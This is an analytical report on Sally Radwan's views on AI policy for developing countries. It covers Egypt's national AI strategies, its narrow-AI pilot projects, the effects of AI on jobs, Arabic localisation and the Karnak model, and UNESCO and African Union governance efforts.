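# Sally Radwan's public positions on AI policy for developing countries

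## Who Sally Radwan is, and the view of AI as a tool for development

Golestan (Sally) Radwan is an Egyptian computer scientist who led Egypt's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) and later became Chief Digital Officer of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Between 2021 and 2026 she gave a few interviews and speeches on how poorer countries should use AI, what they lack, and what say they should have in global rules. Most of her arguments build on the idea, from her years in the Egyptian government, that a developing country should judge AI by what it does for the country's own development goals.

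### Career and public record

Radwan studied computer engineering at Cairo University, then took an MBA at London Business School and a master's degree in clinical engineering at City University of London. According to her official UNEP biography, *Golestan (Sally) Radwan*, she spent more than 17 years in the technology industry in Germany, Austria, the UK and the US, at companies including Novell, Avaya and NTT Data. An earlier OECD biography, *Sally Radwan*, also lists product and engineering management at Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. It gives her last industry post as the London start-up Babylon Health, where she ran a team of doctors, engineers and designers building a mobile platform for diagnosing illness and managing chronic disease. She then became adviser on AI to Egypt's Minister of Communications and Information Technology. By July 2024 she was Chief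 Digital Officer at UNEP, according to *Harnessing AI to accelerate SDGs* (2024), her guest post on a Google website.

Radwan's ministry job brought her into several bodies that come up repeatedly in the interviews. Egypt's cabinet approved the formation of the National Council for Artificial Intelligence in November 2019 to oversee the country's AI strategy, with members from government and outside experts, according to the council's *National AI Strategy*. Radwan was also one of 24 independent experts who drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. She belonged to an expert network at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries with its own AI principles. In 2021 Egypt became the first Arab or African country to sign up to those principles, according to the OECD. Radwan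 also led two working groups, one in the African Union and one in the League of Arab States, that tried to bring their members' AI efforts together.

Her public record on AI and poorer countries is small. The main items are these:

- 2021, as the minister's adviser: the Rathenau Instituut's *Worldwide harmonisation AI can harm regional values*, a question-and-answer interview by a Dutch institute that studies technology and society. It appeared some time before November of that year.
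- March 2022, in the same office: EnterpriseAM's *How the gov't plans to grow the AI sector*, an interview with an Egyptian business daily. The first part, of 20 March, consists of edited excerpts. The second, which Enterprise (2022) ran on 27 March, is mostly a reporter's paraphrase with short quotations.
- February 2025, at UNEP: UNRIC's *AI and the environment* (2025), an interview by the UN's information centre for Western Europe after the AI summit in Paris.
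- May 2026, at UNEP: an interview at the Shanghai Forum, which Zeng (2026) wrote up in *Golestan Sally Radwan's sharing on AI and the Environment at Fudan*.
- 6 July 2026, at UNEP: opening remarks at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The text comes from the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, an automatic transcript with no official standing, in which Radwan's name comes out as "Sally Rawatton". An article on eTrade for all quotes the same closing line under her correct name.
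- July 2026, at UNEP: two texts from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One is a short edited statement, Radwan (2026), *Sustainable AI must balance environmental costs and societal benefits*. The other is a newspaper interview, 21st Century Business Herald's *UNEP Chief Digital Officer* (2026).

In the two interviews she gave while advising the Egyptian government, Radwan mostly uses "we" to mean the government. An adviser explaining a strategy in public has little room to disagree with it, so the interviews show what she was willing to argue for in office, but it is hard to tell how much of it she privately believed. The same caution applies to her UNEP years, when her job was to bring up the environment.

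### Development before the race

Radwan told the Rathenau Instituut in 2021 that Egypt looks at AI "from a development perspective". She meant that the country begins with problems AI might help to solve, and aims for growth and a better quality of life. A year later, she told EnterpriseAM that Egypt wanted to use AI to benefit all Egyptians and was not joining "the global AI race for the sake of it".

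Her tone here is more modest than the strategy's. The National Council warns countries there against being "left behind in the global race for technological dominance", and President Sisi describes Egypt in his foreword as an active global player. But Radwan did want Egypt to build a complete AI industry, with its own skills, institutions and companies, rather than just buy what others make.

The strategy turned this aim into four pillars, which Radwan went through for EnterpriseAM:

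- AI for government adds a layer to the digitisation already under way. Once a service is online, officials ask how AI could make it faster or more personal, and they also put AI into internal work such as procurement, personnel and document handling.
- AI for development takes the technology into sectors that matter for Egypt's goals: agriculture, healthcare, economic planning, manufacturing and infrastructure, and the processing of Arabic by computer. The government picked them for their readiness, their progress in going digital and their benefit to citizens.
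- AI for humans is the training pillar. It runs from public awareness and schoolteachers to university courses and technical specialists.
- AI for international relations covers agreements with governments and companies, about ten of them by March 2022, as well as work in international organisations.

The first phase ran from 2020 to the end of 2022 and focused on training and on pilot projects inside government. Each project was to bring together a local beneficiary, a technology partner and a local team that would learn by building.

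The best support for this approach came four years later, in August 2026, when the World Bank, in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, advised developing countries to adopt available tools first, adapt them to local conditions, and only over time advance toward building frontier systems. A country that starts with frontier systems can spend heavily on copying advanced AI before it has reliable electricity.

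A serious objection is that a country that leaves the most advanced models to others depends on them for access and prices. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes the opportunity to adapt models cheaply as shrinking, because developers have released a steadily smaller share of notable new models openly since 2020. Staying out of the race to build advanced models is a sound choice as long as some developers keep releasing theirs openly. Radwan's 2021 and 2022 interviews do not address what happens if they stop.

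### The choice of narrow AI

Egypt also chose which technology to back based on its development aim. Radwan told EnterpriseAM that the country needed a strategy focused on narrow AI, meaning systems that each handle one kind of task. She described it as a set of advanced methods for finding patterns in data to predict or optimise some value. In its strategy, the National Council dismissed artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any task a human can, as a subject for science-fiction films. It wrote that no current path led to such a machine and that every existing AI system was narrow.

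One of the development projects Radwan described to Enterprise uses AI to screen people with diabetes for eye damage. Type 2 diabetes can cause blindness, so patients should see an eye doctor every year, but Egypt has 10 to 20 million people with diabetes and few eye doctors. A deep-learning system examines a photograph of the patient's eye for early signs of damage and alerts the doctor who treats the diabetes, who can then intervene with medication. Another project was meant to use satellite images to find the boundaries of small plots in the Nile Delta, identify the crop on each, and calculate how much water it needs. In 2021 Radwan said the goal was to predict the exact water needs of any agricultural plot in Egypt. In March 2022 the team was still working on the water calculation.

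Projects like these appeal to governments with little money. Each has a known user and a result that somebody can check, such as whether the system detected eye damage, and each helps scarce specialists serve more people.

ChatGPT came out eight months after the Enterprise interviews. It is one of a class of general-purpose models that can each write, translate, program and answer questions in most fields, so the council's statement that all AI is narrow is out of date. According to the World Bank's summary of the *World Development Report 2026*, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The summary also describes AI as having moved from making predictions to generating content and now to carrying out complex tasks autonomously.

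The second phase of Egypt's AI strategy was due to start in 2022, but plans changed when ChatGPT arrived, according to Middle East AI News' *Egyptian president launches 2025-2030 National AI Strategy*. The new strategy, for 2025 to 2030, includes a national foundation model, which EnterpriseAM describes as an Arabic language model for translation, sentiment analysis and content generation. Egypt has since issued national guidelines on generative AI. Radwan was at UNEP by then, and these policies should not be taken as her position.

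As a way of choosing projects, though, the narrow focus has held up better than the theory behind it. The World Bank finds that governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly rely on predictive AI, for jobs such as decision support, mapping and early warning, and attributes most of the visible gains in public services to it. The 2022 plan looks weakest on language tasks. Egypt's Hudhud app, for example, is a chatbot that advises smallholders on crops, pests and prices. Developers can now base such a tool on a general model, and the World Bank sets out a design for a farm-advice service that does this.

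Radwan has come to use general-purpose models while trying to restrict them. In February 2025 she told UNRIC that large language models, the type behind ChatGPT, write fluent sentences without understanding them and often make things up. At the time, UNEP was adapting existing models to answer only from scientific reports it had approved. Her description of a system that cannot check itself was already becoming outdated, as she partly conceded by mentioning newer "reasoning" models that check their content before they respond. By May 2026 she was complaining to Zeng about waste instead. She asked whether small models for different tasks, called up on demand, might be the answer, an idea fairly close to her starting position in 2022.

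### Does AI create more jobs than it destroys?

When Egypt was drawing up its strategy, people kept asking about job losses. According to EnterpriseAM, Radwan replied that countries that absorb AI into their economies gain more value than they are likely to lose, and that AI tends to create more jobs than it destroys. She said AI will still displace people because the new jobs are of different kinds, so the government has to retrain the population and preserve existing jobs where it can.

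Radwan said of the fear of job losses that "the data proves otherwise", but the excerpts do not include the data. The National Council's strategy relied on forecasts by the consultancies PwC and Accenture, e.g. that AI would contribute about 7.5% of Egypt's GDP by 2030, but growth forecasts are not evidence about employment. The council was also more guarded than Radwan, its adviser. It named rising unemployment as the most notable risk and said the benefits depended on investment and retraining.

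Newer estimates favour Radwan's view. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make a further 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. So in developing countries AI might help between three and four jobs for each one it might replace, compared with about 1.3 in rich countries. The World Bank also reports that ChatGPT has displaced far more work in high-income countries than in developing ones, where employment has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. This does not show that AI caused the rise, since sectors full of office work often grow as a country gets richer.

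*Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a working paper of the International Labour Organization (ILO) with two World Bank co-authors, is the most damaging reply. It uses an index that scores nearly 30,000 work tasks by how much of each generative AI could do. A job is open to automation if AI can do nearly all of its tasks, but the worker is more likely to benefit if AI can do some of them and people must still do the rest. The researchers then matched occupations with labour surveys from 50 countries and, where they had the data, checked who had internet access.

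People in jobs open to automation, mostly clerical ones, tend to be online even in poor countries, so AI can reach their work quickly, but many of the workers AI could help are offline. In earlier work by the same researchers on Latin America and the Caribbean, nearly half of the jobs that could benefit from AI lacked the digital tools at work to do so. Developing countries may therefore experience the disruption before any productivity gains, which may not come at all. The ILO had already warned in May 2025 that lower exposure does not mean lower risk where digital access is limited or labour protection is weak (UN News, 2025).

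Gmyrek and colleagues also worry about which jobs would be lost. Office posts make up a large part of the good skilled jobs in poorer countries, and in today's rich countries clerical work was a common way into stable employment, particularly for women. AI could close off that route in poorer countries before it is well established. They also find, from surveys of what people do at work, that workers in developing countries perform far fewer analytical tasks than people with the same job title in rich ones. The standard figures therefore probably overstate AI's effect on these workers, including the gains.

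This is directly relevant to Egypt's first pillar. Several of the government projects Radwan described in 2022 automate clerical work such as document processing, correspondence, tax collection, and routine civil rulings on matters like alimony. The World Bank finds that public administration has more tasks open to generative AI than other sectors, especially in low- and lower-middle-income countries. If the government follows the plan, it will test the jobs claim on its own staff, in a country where the OECD already notes high youth unemployment. Radwan's answer was retraining, but demand for new AI skills has so far been mainly in a few advanced economies and in highly skilled occupations.

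The modest version of the claim is plausible on present evidence: AI has not caused mass job losses in developing countries, and more of their workers stand to gain from it than to be replaced. The stronger version, that AI creates more jobs than it destroys, was unproven in 2022 and remains so. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* describes the spread of generative AI across occupations as only beginning in middle-income countries, and it leaves out low-income countries for lack of data. Adoption alone also does not deliver the gain Radwan promised. At current levels of exposure and use, the World Bank expects a much smaller productivity boost in developing economies than in advanced ones.

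Radwan does not repeat the jobs claim in her 2025 and 2026 statements. When Zeng asked in May 2026 whether AI would narrow or widen the gap between developed and developing countries, she said the answer was not straightforward. She mentioned personalised learning and quicker access to knowledge as possible benefits, but most of her reply was about how AI deepens existing divides, both between rich and poor nations and between companies in the same country.

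## Data, local languages and skills: building AI at home

Radwan's case for building AI at home began with criticism of imported products. In 2021 she told the Rathenau Instituut of a "huge concern" in African and Arab countries that large multinationals were imposing AI products on them without properly assessing what local markets needed, and often without training the products on local data. She said that in many cases the products were "misleading and just plain wrong and damaging", but did not name one.

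A year later she told EnterpriseAM that Egypt's priority was to localise AI development rather than import the technology. Localisation means building or adapting AI for local data, language and needs, which can range from adjusting a foreign model to training a new one. Radwan did not say how far Egypt should go, but she named Arabic processing as a priority. She had also pressed for localisation, and for countries' control of their own data, in UNESCO's text on AI ethics.

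Arabic supports Radwan's argument well. Its letters change shape with their place in the word, usage varies from country to country, and everyday speech differs from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The OECD interviewed her, among many others, for its 2024 review of Egypt's AI policy. The review found that GPT-4 and other leading models of the time could read and write Arabic but seemed to work best in the standard form. An Egyptian farmer asking a question in dialect might have got a worse answer than someone writing in Modern Standard Arabic. Newer models have since replaced the ones reviewed, so the gap may be smaller now. The World Bank also warns that a tool trained in rich countries may give advice that does not fit local norms.

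At UNEP, Radwan talked more about data that is hard to combine than about missing local data. In February 2025 she told UNRIC that organisations often manage environmental data poorly. They have no standard protocols for securing it and no common framework for exchanging it, so two biodiversity datasets may be incompatible. Outside climate science, there is also no authority like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to help users decide which dataset to trust. That December she told a UN Environment Assembly event that there was plenty of data but little insight, with problems in quality, compatibility, governance, access and capacity, according to the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Transparency takes center stage at UNEA-7 event on digital solutions* (2025).

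### The three-party model

Radwan's method for building AI in Egypt was to give every project a beneficiary, a technology partner and a local team. The beneficiary could be a ministry, a school or a company in Egypt, and the partner could be Egyptian or foreign. The local team would work with both and learn to take a project from start to production. She told the Rathenau Instituut that this was very different from "just playing around with some models".

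Her example was the irrigation project, which brought together the communications and agriculture ministries, Microsoft, and the mapping-software company Esri. Put together from her 2021 and 2022 interviews, it works like this:

1. The agriculture ministry has the problem: Egypt needs to know how much water each plot requires.
2. The technology partners help the team scan satellite images for the edges of each plot. Plots in the Nile Delta are very small, and it is hard to tell who owns what.
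3. The system identifies the crop growing on each plot.
4. A model combines the crop and its stage of growth with the plot's size, the soil moisture and the weather, and predicts how much water the plot needs.

Radwan did not say who was on the local team. In EnterpriseAM's 2022 account of the model, the third party is the government. By 2024 the two versions had more or less merged. According to the OECD, the Applied Innovation Center (AIC), which the communications ministry set up in 2020, brings a ministry and a technology company together in a project team, where the company provides training and the ministry provides knowledge of its field.

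The partners also share the intellectual property in the pilot. Usually the Egyptian government gets the right to use the product inside Egypt, and the company can sell it abroad. This is a reasonable deal for a government with little money. But Radwan hoped in 2021 that Egypt would roll out such projects across Africa and the Arab states, and if the partner is foreign, much of the income from those sales probably won't reach Egypt.

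It is unclear what became of the irrigation tool. By 2024 the AIC had built systems that map land use and crops and produce statistics for officials, which covers much of steps 2 and 3. The Government of Egypt's second national strategy, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, covers 2025 to 2030 and lists smart water management for agriculture among potential uses of AI. The same list includes eye screening, which the AIC had already developed, so the listing does not prove that the original project failed. But there is no public sign that farmers ever received the plot-by-plot water predictions.

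### The Centre of Excellence and the eye-screening project

In March 2022 Egypt was also building an online AI Centre of Excellence, under a twinning agreement to replicate one in Singapore. Radwan told EnterpriseAM that risk was a big barrier for private companies, and that the Centre would remove it from the first stage. The Centre would help an organisation identify its problem and then build a "minimal viable model", a prototype just complete enough to test the idea. The organisation would start paying for the full system only after that. The Centre would also put tested and certified components on a platform, so that start-ups and researchers could reuse them and build more cheaply.

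This makes sense where few organisations have used AI. A company that has never seen AI work on its own data has little basis for judging a proposal, and a public prototype provides that basis. However, the Centre only moves the risk to the state. A free prototype is also a poor test of demand, because an organisation can accept one even if it cannot afford to run the finished system.

The diabetic eye-screening project has got further than the irrigation tool. In 2022 it was a joint project of the communications and health ministries. By 2024 the AIC had developed the screening application and was working on a plan to reach one million people, according to the OECD. In February 2026 ITIDA, the state's IT industry agency, announced that locally trained systems for detecting diabetic eye disease were available to partners, in collaboration with the UN Development Programme. The announcement,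 *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), doesn't include the number of patients screened or an accuracy figure. It also doesn't compare the system with a foreign one on the same Egyptian patients, which would be the fairest test of Radwan's argument about local data.

### Training people and keeping them

Radwan told EnterpriseAM that Egypt's AI training framework had separate tracks for technical and non-technical roles, and that the government ranked technical roles by how many people the industry needed in each. *Egypt’s AI strategy is more about development than AI*, a 2021 article on the OECD's AI policy site, probably by Radwan, shows the two tracks as pyramids, with many people at the bottom who need a general awareness of AI and a few at the top who need deep expertise. The planners used the pyramids to estimate how many people each programme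 should train, because they had no reliable labour market data.

Some of the programmes were already running. A pilot in ten high schools was introducing pupils to AI through small projects on computer boards, and the government was designing a course for their teachers. Graduates could take a nine-month diploma with the French engineering school EPITA or a professional master's degree with the University of Ottawa. The article also acknowledges that some workers cannot retrain. Its one success story, which it describes as exceptional, is a telecoms operator that redesigned a whole department's jobs after AI had replaced them.

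In her known statements, in English and Arabic, Radwan talks about training people but not about keeping them in Egypt. The government acknowledged in its first strategy that skilled AI workers were hard to attract and retain. The OECD reports, using LinkedIn data, that more people with AI skills left Egypt than arrived in 2021. Managers of AI start-ups told the OECD that they struggled to hire experienced specialists. Egypt had few postgraduate programmes in AI, so good students went abroad for doctorates and often stayed there.

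Egypt also had too few jobs for its graduates in information and communications technology. Only about two-thirds of them had work in 2021, and among recent graduates, 74% of men and 21% of women did. Training more people without creating more jobs could add to the number who leave the country.

Abdel Fattah argues in *Highly Skilled Migration to the Gulf States* that skilled workers' emigration to the Gulf also benefits Egypt by lowering unemployment and bringing in remittances. This is a good point about the economy as a whole, but these benefits do not help a ministry whose engineers have left. The three-party model depends on Egyptians knowing how to run a system after the partner leaves. If the few who know how move to Dubai, the ministry will depend on its supplier again.

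The second strategy lists "human capital flight" as a threat and aims to double the number of AI professionals to 30,000 by 2030. The government also plans a research fund with grants and scholarships for young scholars, according to Farahat's *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (2026). The fund could give some of them a reason to stay. Most of the large figures still concern training, though. For example, an agreement with Microsoft includes a commitment to train 100,000 young professionals and government staff, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt, Microsoft Explore Integration of Arabic LLM Karnak with Azure Cloud* (2026).

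### Should a country fix its records first?

Umar Saif, a computer scientist and former technology minister of Pakistan who has since founded an AI company, would start instead with government data. In a March 2026 podcast interview, VoxDev's *AI policy in developing countries*, he argued that the main obstacle is that officials keep this data in separate silos because controlling it gives them power. He thinks technology ministers who build data centres before dealing with this are making a serious mistake.

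His evidence comes from the Pakistani province of Punjab. When his team put land records into a live database, the area of farmland appeared to grow by 20% each time the government bought wheat. Local elites had been manipulating the paper records to take subsidies meant for small farmers, so an AI model trained on those records would have learned from fraudulent data. In another project, vaccinators used cheap smartphones to log the location of each vaccination. The resulting map showed that the programme reached only 18% of the province's area, though officials had thought coverage was adequate. Neither project needed advanced technology, and the hard part was persuading politicians and officials to allow them.

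Saif and Radwan both want AI to use local data, but she would start with a project and a partner, while he would start with the records. The OECD's findings on Egypt mostly support Saif. People working in Egyptian AI complained about a lack of open datasets and about data that was too poor or too badly labelled for training. When the OECD did its review, the government had not yet issued the regulations needed to enforce its 2020 data protection law. It has made progress since. Farahat reports that in September 2025 Egypt published its first comprehensive policy for opening up non-sensitive government data, and that it set up a data protection centre the same year.

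Still, some projects do not have to wait for the records. The irrigation project could identify plots and crops from satellite images, and Saif's own team used free satellite images to predict crop yields. Starting with the project works best where a team can gather the data itself. For taxes, land ownership or medical histories, the government has to organize its records first.

### Adapting a foreign model

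Saif also doubts that most countries can or should train their own frontier models. Open models, including those from China, are improving quickly, so he would fine-tune one by training it further on local data. The World Bank likewise advises adapting before trying to build, and it expects adaptation to bring developing countries the largest benefits.

Egypt has done much the same in practice. In February 2026 the government launched Karnak, its national large language model. Its developer, the Applied Innovation Center, explains in *Karnak* that engineers started from Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They added layers, which raised its size from about 30 to 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also changed how it splits up Arabic text, so that words break into fewer fragments, and then trained it on more data and on examples of instructions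 with good answers. MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM* reports that, according to the ministry, the extra material came from Egypt and the wider Arab world.

In April 2026 officials were discussing with Microsoft how to integrate Karnak with the company's cloud in Egypt, according to MEA Tech Watch. So the national model has a Chinese base and may run on an American company's computers. It still counts as localisation, but it combines the local development and imports that Radwan contrasted in 2022.

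ITIDA describes the locally built Karnak as the highest-ranking Arabic model in two size classes, 30 to 40 billion and 70 to 80 billion parameters. These rankings don't compare it with the much larger models behind services like ChatGPT.

Horus, a smaller Egyptian model with 4 billion parameters, has more mixed results. Middle East AI News reports that it scored 88% on MMLU, a broad English-language test of knowledge, against 73% for a Qwen model of the same size and about 70% for larger models from Meta and Google. iAfrica reports that it scored 33% on AraMath, a test of mathematics in Arabic, against Qwen's 40%. These results show that Egyptian developers can build a competitive small model, but not that a local model is better at Arabic. Neither test covers Egyptian dialect, where local data should help the most.

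The best evidence on dialect comes from an AIC system that transcribes spoken Egyptian Arabic, which courts have used to record judges' decisions. The Government of Egypt puts the system's accuracy at 94.1% and calls that the highest in the world for the Egyptian accent. Of all the Egyptian projects, this one most supports Radwan's decision to prioritize Arabic, because it does a routine job in the language people actually speak.

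### From pilots to working systems

According to EnterpriseAM's paraphrase, Radwan said in March 2022 that wider use of AI required incentives for investors, less bureaucracy, ways to import technology and more reliance on pilot projects. In July 2026, by contrast, she complained of "AI pilotitis". She said that large amounts of money go into small, quick and highly visible prototypes, and that many stop working when somebody tries to scale them up because the funding, data or people are not there.

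Her description fits what the OECD had found in Egypt two years earlier, though she was talking about AI in general and did not mention the country. The three-party model had produced some successful projects, but partner ministries had no clear way to fund them. Officials had to approve each project's budget separately, and a project could stall even when it had a budget. The AIC relied on ministries to bring it problems, but while some understood AI well, others lacked basic awareness of it. Research money was also short. Egypt's main science fund made two calls for AI projects, in 2019 and 2020, offering grants of about $100,000 each, and did not repeat them.

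Radwan's two statements are compatible. In 2022 few Egyptian officials had seen AI work in their own field, and a pilot was a cheap way to show them. She had also said in 2021 that the aim was to get projects into production. The mistake in the Egyptian plan was to make pilots easy while leaving production to a slow budget process. The OECD's remedy was to give each ministry a mandate and its own AI budget, approved as a whole instead of in pieces. A stricter rule would be to start a pilot only when the beneficiary has set aside money and staff for the full system. That would rule out some useful experiments, but the remaining pilots would have a better chance of lasting.

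The 2025-2030 strategy deals with some of these weaknesses. Its six pillars are governance, technology, data, infrastructure, a business ecosystem and talent, which are mostly things a country needs to build AI. The first strategy had four pillars, mostly about what AI was for, and treated data and infrastructure only as supporting "enablers". The Egyptian government now plans Arabic datasets for particular sectors, a data-exchange platform and dedicated research funding, and it wants at least 250 successful AI companies.

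The national model, Karnak, is the most visible part of the new strategy, and it too could suffer from pilotitis. ITIDA announced several services built on it, including a tutor for high-school pupils and an assistant that helps citizens and small businesses with regulations. These services will need money and staff for years after launch.

The plan may change again. In September 2026 the planning minister said Egypt had begun working with the OECD on a five-year AI strategy, according to Business Today Egypt's *Egypt works with OECD on five-year national AI strategy* (2026). MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Begins OECD Cooperation on Five-Year AI Strategy* notes that it is unclear whether this will strengthen, replace or follow the 2025-2030 strategy.

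## Global rules, local values and a seat at the table

While Egypt was planning its AI projects, Radwan was helping to draft the UNESCO Recommendation, a non-binding text on AI ethics. She wanted it to cover the whole world but worried that shared rules would override the values of societies like Egypt's.

### A common text and local values

Radwan told the Rathenau Instituut that countries, regions and companies had each written their own ethical standards for AI, and that most of these represented only particular groups. UNESCO was trying to include people who don't normally get a say. She thought this made UNESCO's document important even though it would not be binding.

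Radwan said UNESCO had consulted people in each region, but it had been very hard to get opinions on something many of them did not fully understand. Ideally, she said, a huge global training effort would have come before the ethics text, but there wasn't time. She did not think only developing countries had this problem.

On values, Radwan said there was "some fear of too much standardisation" in Egypt. She described Arab and African societies as somewhat conservative, with great respect for family and religious tradition. Her most specific examples were medical decisions about whether to continue treating a patient or move to palliative care, whether to isolate a patient from the family, and whether to end a life once every treatment has failed.

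Hospitals may use AI software that recommends treatment. If the developers trained it on records from a country where doctors stop treatment sooner, it could steer an Egyptian doctor towards a choice the family would find unacceptable, even though the medical reasoning was sound.

Good evidence now shows that global rules need local testing. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN scientific panel reported in November 2026 that there are large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A company that tests its safeguards only in English may therefore leave speakers of other languages less protected. But the panel's findings support applying the same standard properly everywhere, while Radwan's medical examples support letting the standard differ.

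Radwan also worried that member states would weaken the text. In other organisations, she had seen negotiators start with a strong draft and keep "watering it down" until it meant very little. Her own wish to protect local values adds to the problem, because every state that wants an exception for its traditions gives negotiators another reason to choose vaguer words.

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation unanimously in November 2021. The *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023), from Egypt's National Council for AI, later described most international recommendations on AI as "non-binding and quite generic", which suggests that Radwan's fear was justified. But the Recommendation was specific enough for critics to use. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), by the Egyptian rights group AFTE, cited its provisions on human rights impact assessments,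 oversight and remedies to criticize the government's plans.

### The readiness assessment

To avoid weakening demanding clauses that some countries could not yet meet, the drafters used a readiness assessment, which shows how far a country is able to carry out the Recommendation. Radwan hoped that member states would then endorse the whole text, accepting that some parts were not yet relevant to them.

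She explained the need for it by comparing Finland with Egypt. Training 1% of Finland's 5.5 million people in AI means reaching 55,000. In Egypt, 1% is about a million people, "maybe 40% of whom are illiterate to begin with". The 40% was a rough guess in an interview, not an official statistic.

The difference in population matters less in this comparison than how much education people already have, since a country with about 18 times as many people also has more teachers. A course that assumes everyone can read will fail in a country where many adults can't, whatever the country's size.

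Radwan's solution, letting countries apply a clause when they are ready, works well for differences in capacity but does little about differences in values, the other problem she raised. A country with too few specialists to audit AI systems can train more and apply the clause later, but having more auditors will not lead a country to accept a clause it rejects on religious grounds.

Governments can also use stages as an excuse for delay. Egypt's communications ministry had six months to finalise the regulations for the 2020 data protection law, but AFTE notes that it took until November 2025.

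Many countries have at least started using the tool. In 2023 UNESCO was working on it with 50 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos defended it much as Radwan had, saying that countries were at different stages and no single approach would fit them all. Kazakhstan began its assessment in May 2026, AI Spectrum India reports. The figure of 50 includes countries that were still working on their assessments, so it is weak evidence of how many have changed a law or policy as a result.

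The UN Development Programme (UNDP) now has a similar tool. UNDP completed 26 national assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

Egypt's communications ministry and UNESCO launched Egypt's AI readiness report in September 2025 with EU funding, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025). Farahat, the report's lead expert, wrote in February 2026 that Egypt still needed comprehensive frameworks for AI governance, data protection and ethics. This is a useful result for a voluntary exercise because it gives Egyptians an official starting point for asking what the government has done since.

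### Speaking together

Radwan told EnterpriseAM in 2022 that the global AI race was "very skewed" and that a country that was not an active player would not get a seat at the table. She argued that African and Arab countries should therefore join discussions on developing regulations, and unify their voices to carry more weight.

She had already told a technology conference in Cairo that Africa needed a unified voice on data protection, AI ethics and training, according to Egypt Independent. The conference took place a month after Egypt proposed an African working group on AI.

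The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) supports her diagnosis. It describes Africa's presence in global AI talks as limited because developed countries host most of the meetings, travel is expensive, and African experts often lack information about events or the technical background to take part. Its proposed remedies include training diplomats, agreeing on common positions before major meetings, and bidding to host some of them.

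The strategy took nearly five years to produce:

- In October 2019 Egypt won the chair of the African Union's committee on communications, according to Egypt Today. At the same meeting, in Sharm El Sheikh, the committee asked member states to set up a working group on AI. Its tasks included studying a common African stance and a training framework for the continent.
- On 3 and 4 December the group held its first session in Cairo, where it discussed Egypt's proposal for a joint strategy and position, DataGuidance's *African Bodies* reports.
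- The group met again online in February 2021. The main result of these early meetings was a common position paper on Africa's priorities for AI, according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group*.
- In November 2023 the communications committee approved a conceptual framework for the strategy.
- In July 2024 the African Union's Executive Council adopted the finished strategy in Accra.

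Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, later said Egypt had led a coalition of about 20 African countries in crafting the strategy, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That article covers a 2024 meeting of the African group and the OECD, unrelated to the UN dialogue of the same name. The African Union, however, says its Commission led the work and the working group was one contributor among many, alongside the Union's own agencies, regional economic blocs and UNESCO.

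The African Union might well have produced a strategy without the working group. In the Egyptian Gazette, Fawzi described another group of experts who were drafting an African AI strategy with support from the Union's panel on emerging technologies and expected to launch it in early 2023. Egypt can reasonably take credit for proposing the working group early and keeping it going, but not for the final text.

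Radwan's own contribution is harder to establish. She had led the African group, but the UN's telecommunications agency lists her at UNEP by August 2023, before the committee approved the framework (ITU, 2023). The strategy's acknowledgments do not include her name. The strategy's first guiding principle, "Local First", resembles what she had argued for years, though many other Africans had argued the same.

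The Arab group, which Egypt proposed and led from 2019 (OECD, *Arab AI Working Group*, 2025), has also produced documents. The Arab League had endorsed a joint AI strategy and an ethics charter by August 2025, according to allAfrica's *Egypt Proposes Arab AI Council to Strengthen Regional Cooperation* (2025). The news agency IANS reports that the League described the charter as a guide to responsible AI that respects "cultural specificities and social values". That description is close to Radwan's position in 2021.

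But Pericas notes that the Arab region still lacks a harmonised framework for governing AI. In July 2026 Arab states elected Egypt to chair a new working group that will draft governance guidance and work out how to implement the charter, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026).

Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, questions whether a common voice is enough. He argues that African governments are writing rules early and often well, but risk "governance without power". Technology companies follow rules when a government can audit and punish them and controls something they need, such as a large market, public contracts, data or infrastructure. He considers Egypt the clearest African example of a state-led approach, but thinks its model is hard to export without a bigger market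 or the support of a coalition.

Sidney proposes that African countries agree on basic rules for data and automated decisions, write them into shared procurement standards, and bargain with suppliers together. This is a better plan than a common position paper, since a company can ignore a paper more easily than the terms of a contract it wants to win. It also builds on Radwan's argument. Countries have to agree on what they want before they can bargain for it, and the working groups gave them a place to reach that agreement.

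### Local values and human rights

Governments can also use local values to dismiss complaints about privacy, free speech or discrimination. If a country may adapt global ethics to its own traditions, its government will usually decide what those traditions are. Radwan mentioned privacy and individual rights in 2021 as part of what makes an AI system trustworthy, but she did not say which should take priority when a local value and an individual right conflict.

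Her medical examples show why this matters, because a family may want treatment to continue when the patient wants it to stop. Respecting family tradition then protects the family's wishes, but not necessarily the patient's.

AFTE's July 2026 assessment strengthens the objection, although it is about Egypt's AI policy in general, not arguments from culture. The government plans to use AI to gauge public opinion, help make policy and assess court cases. AFTE warns that such services could become surveillance tools in a country where the authorities already control public opinion in various ways. It also found that the government had consulted companies, technical experts and public bodies, but not parliament or civil society.

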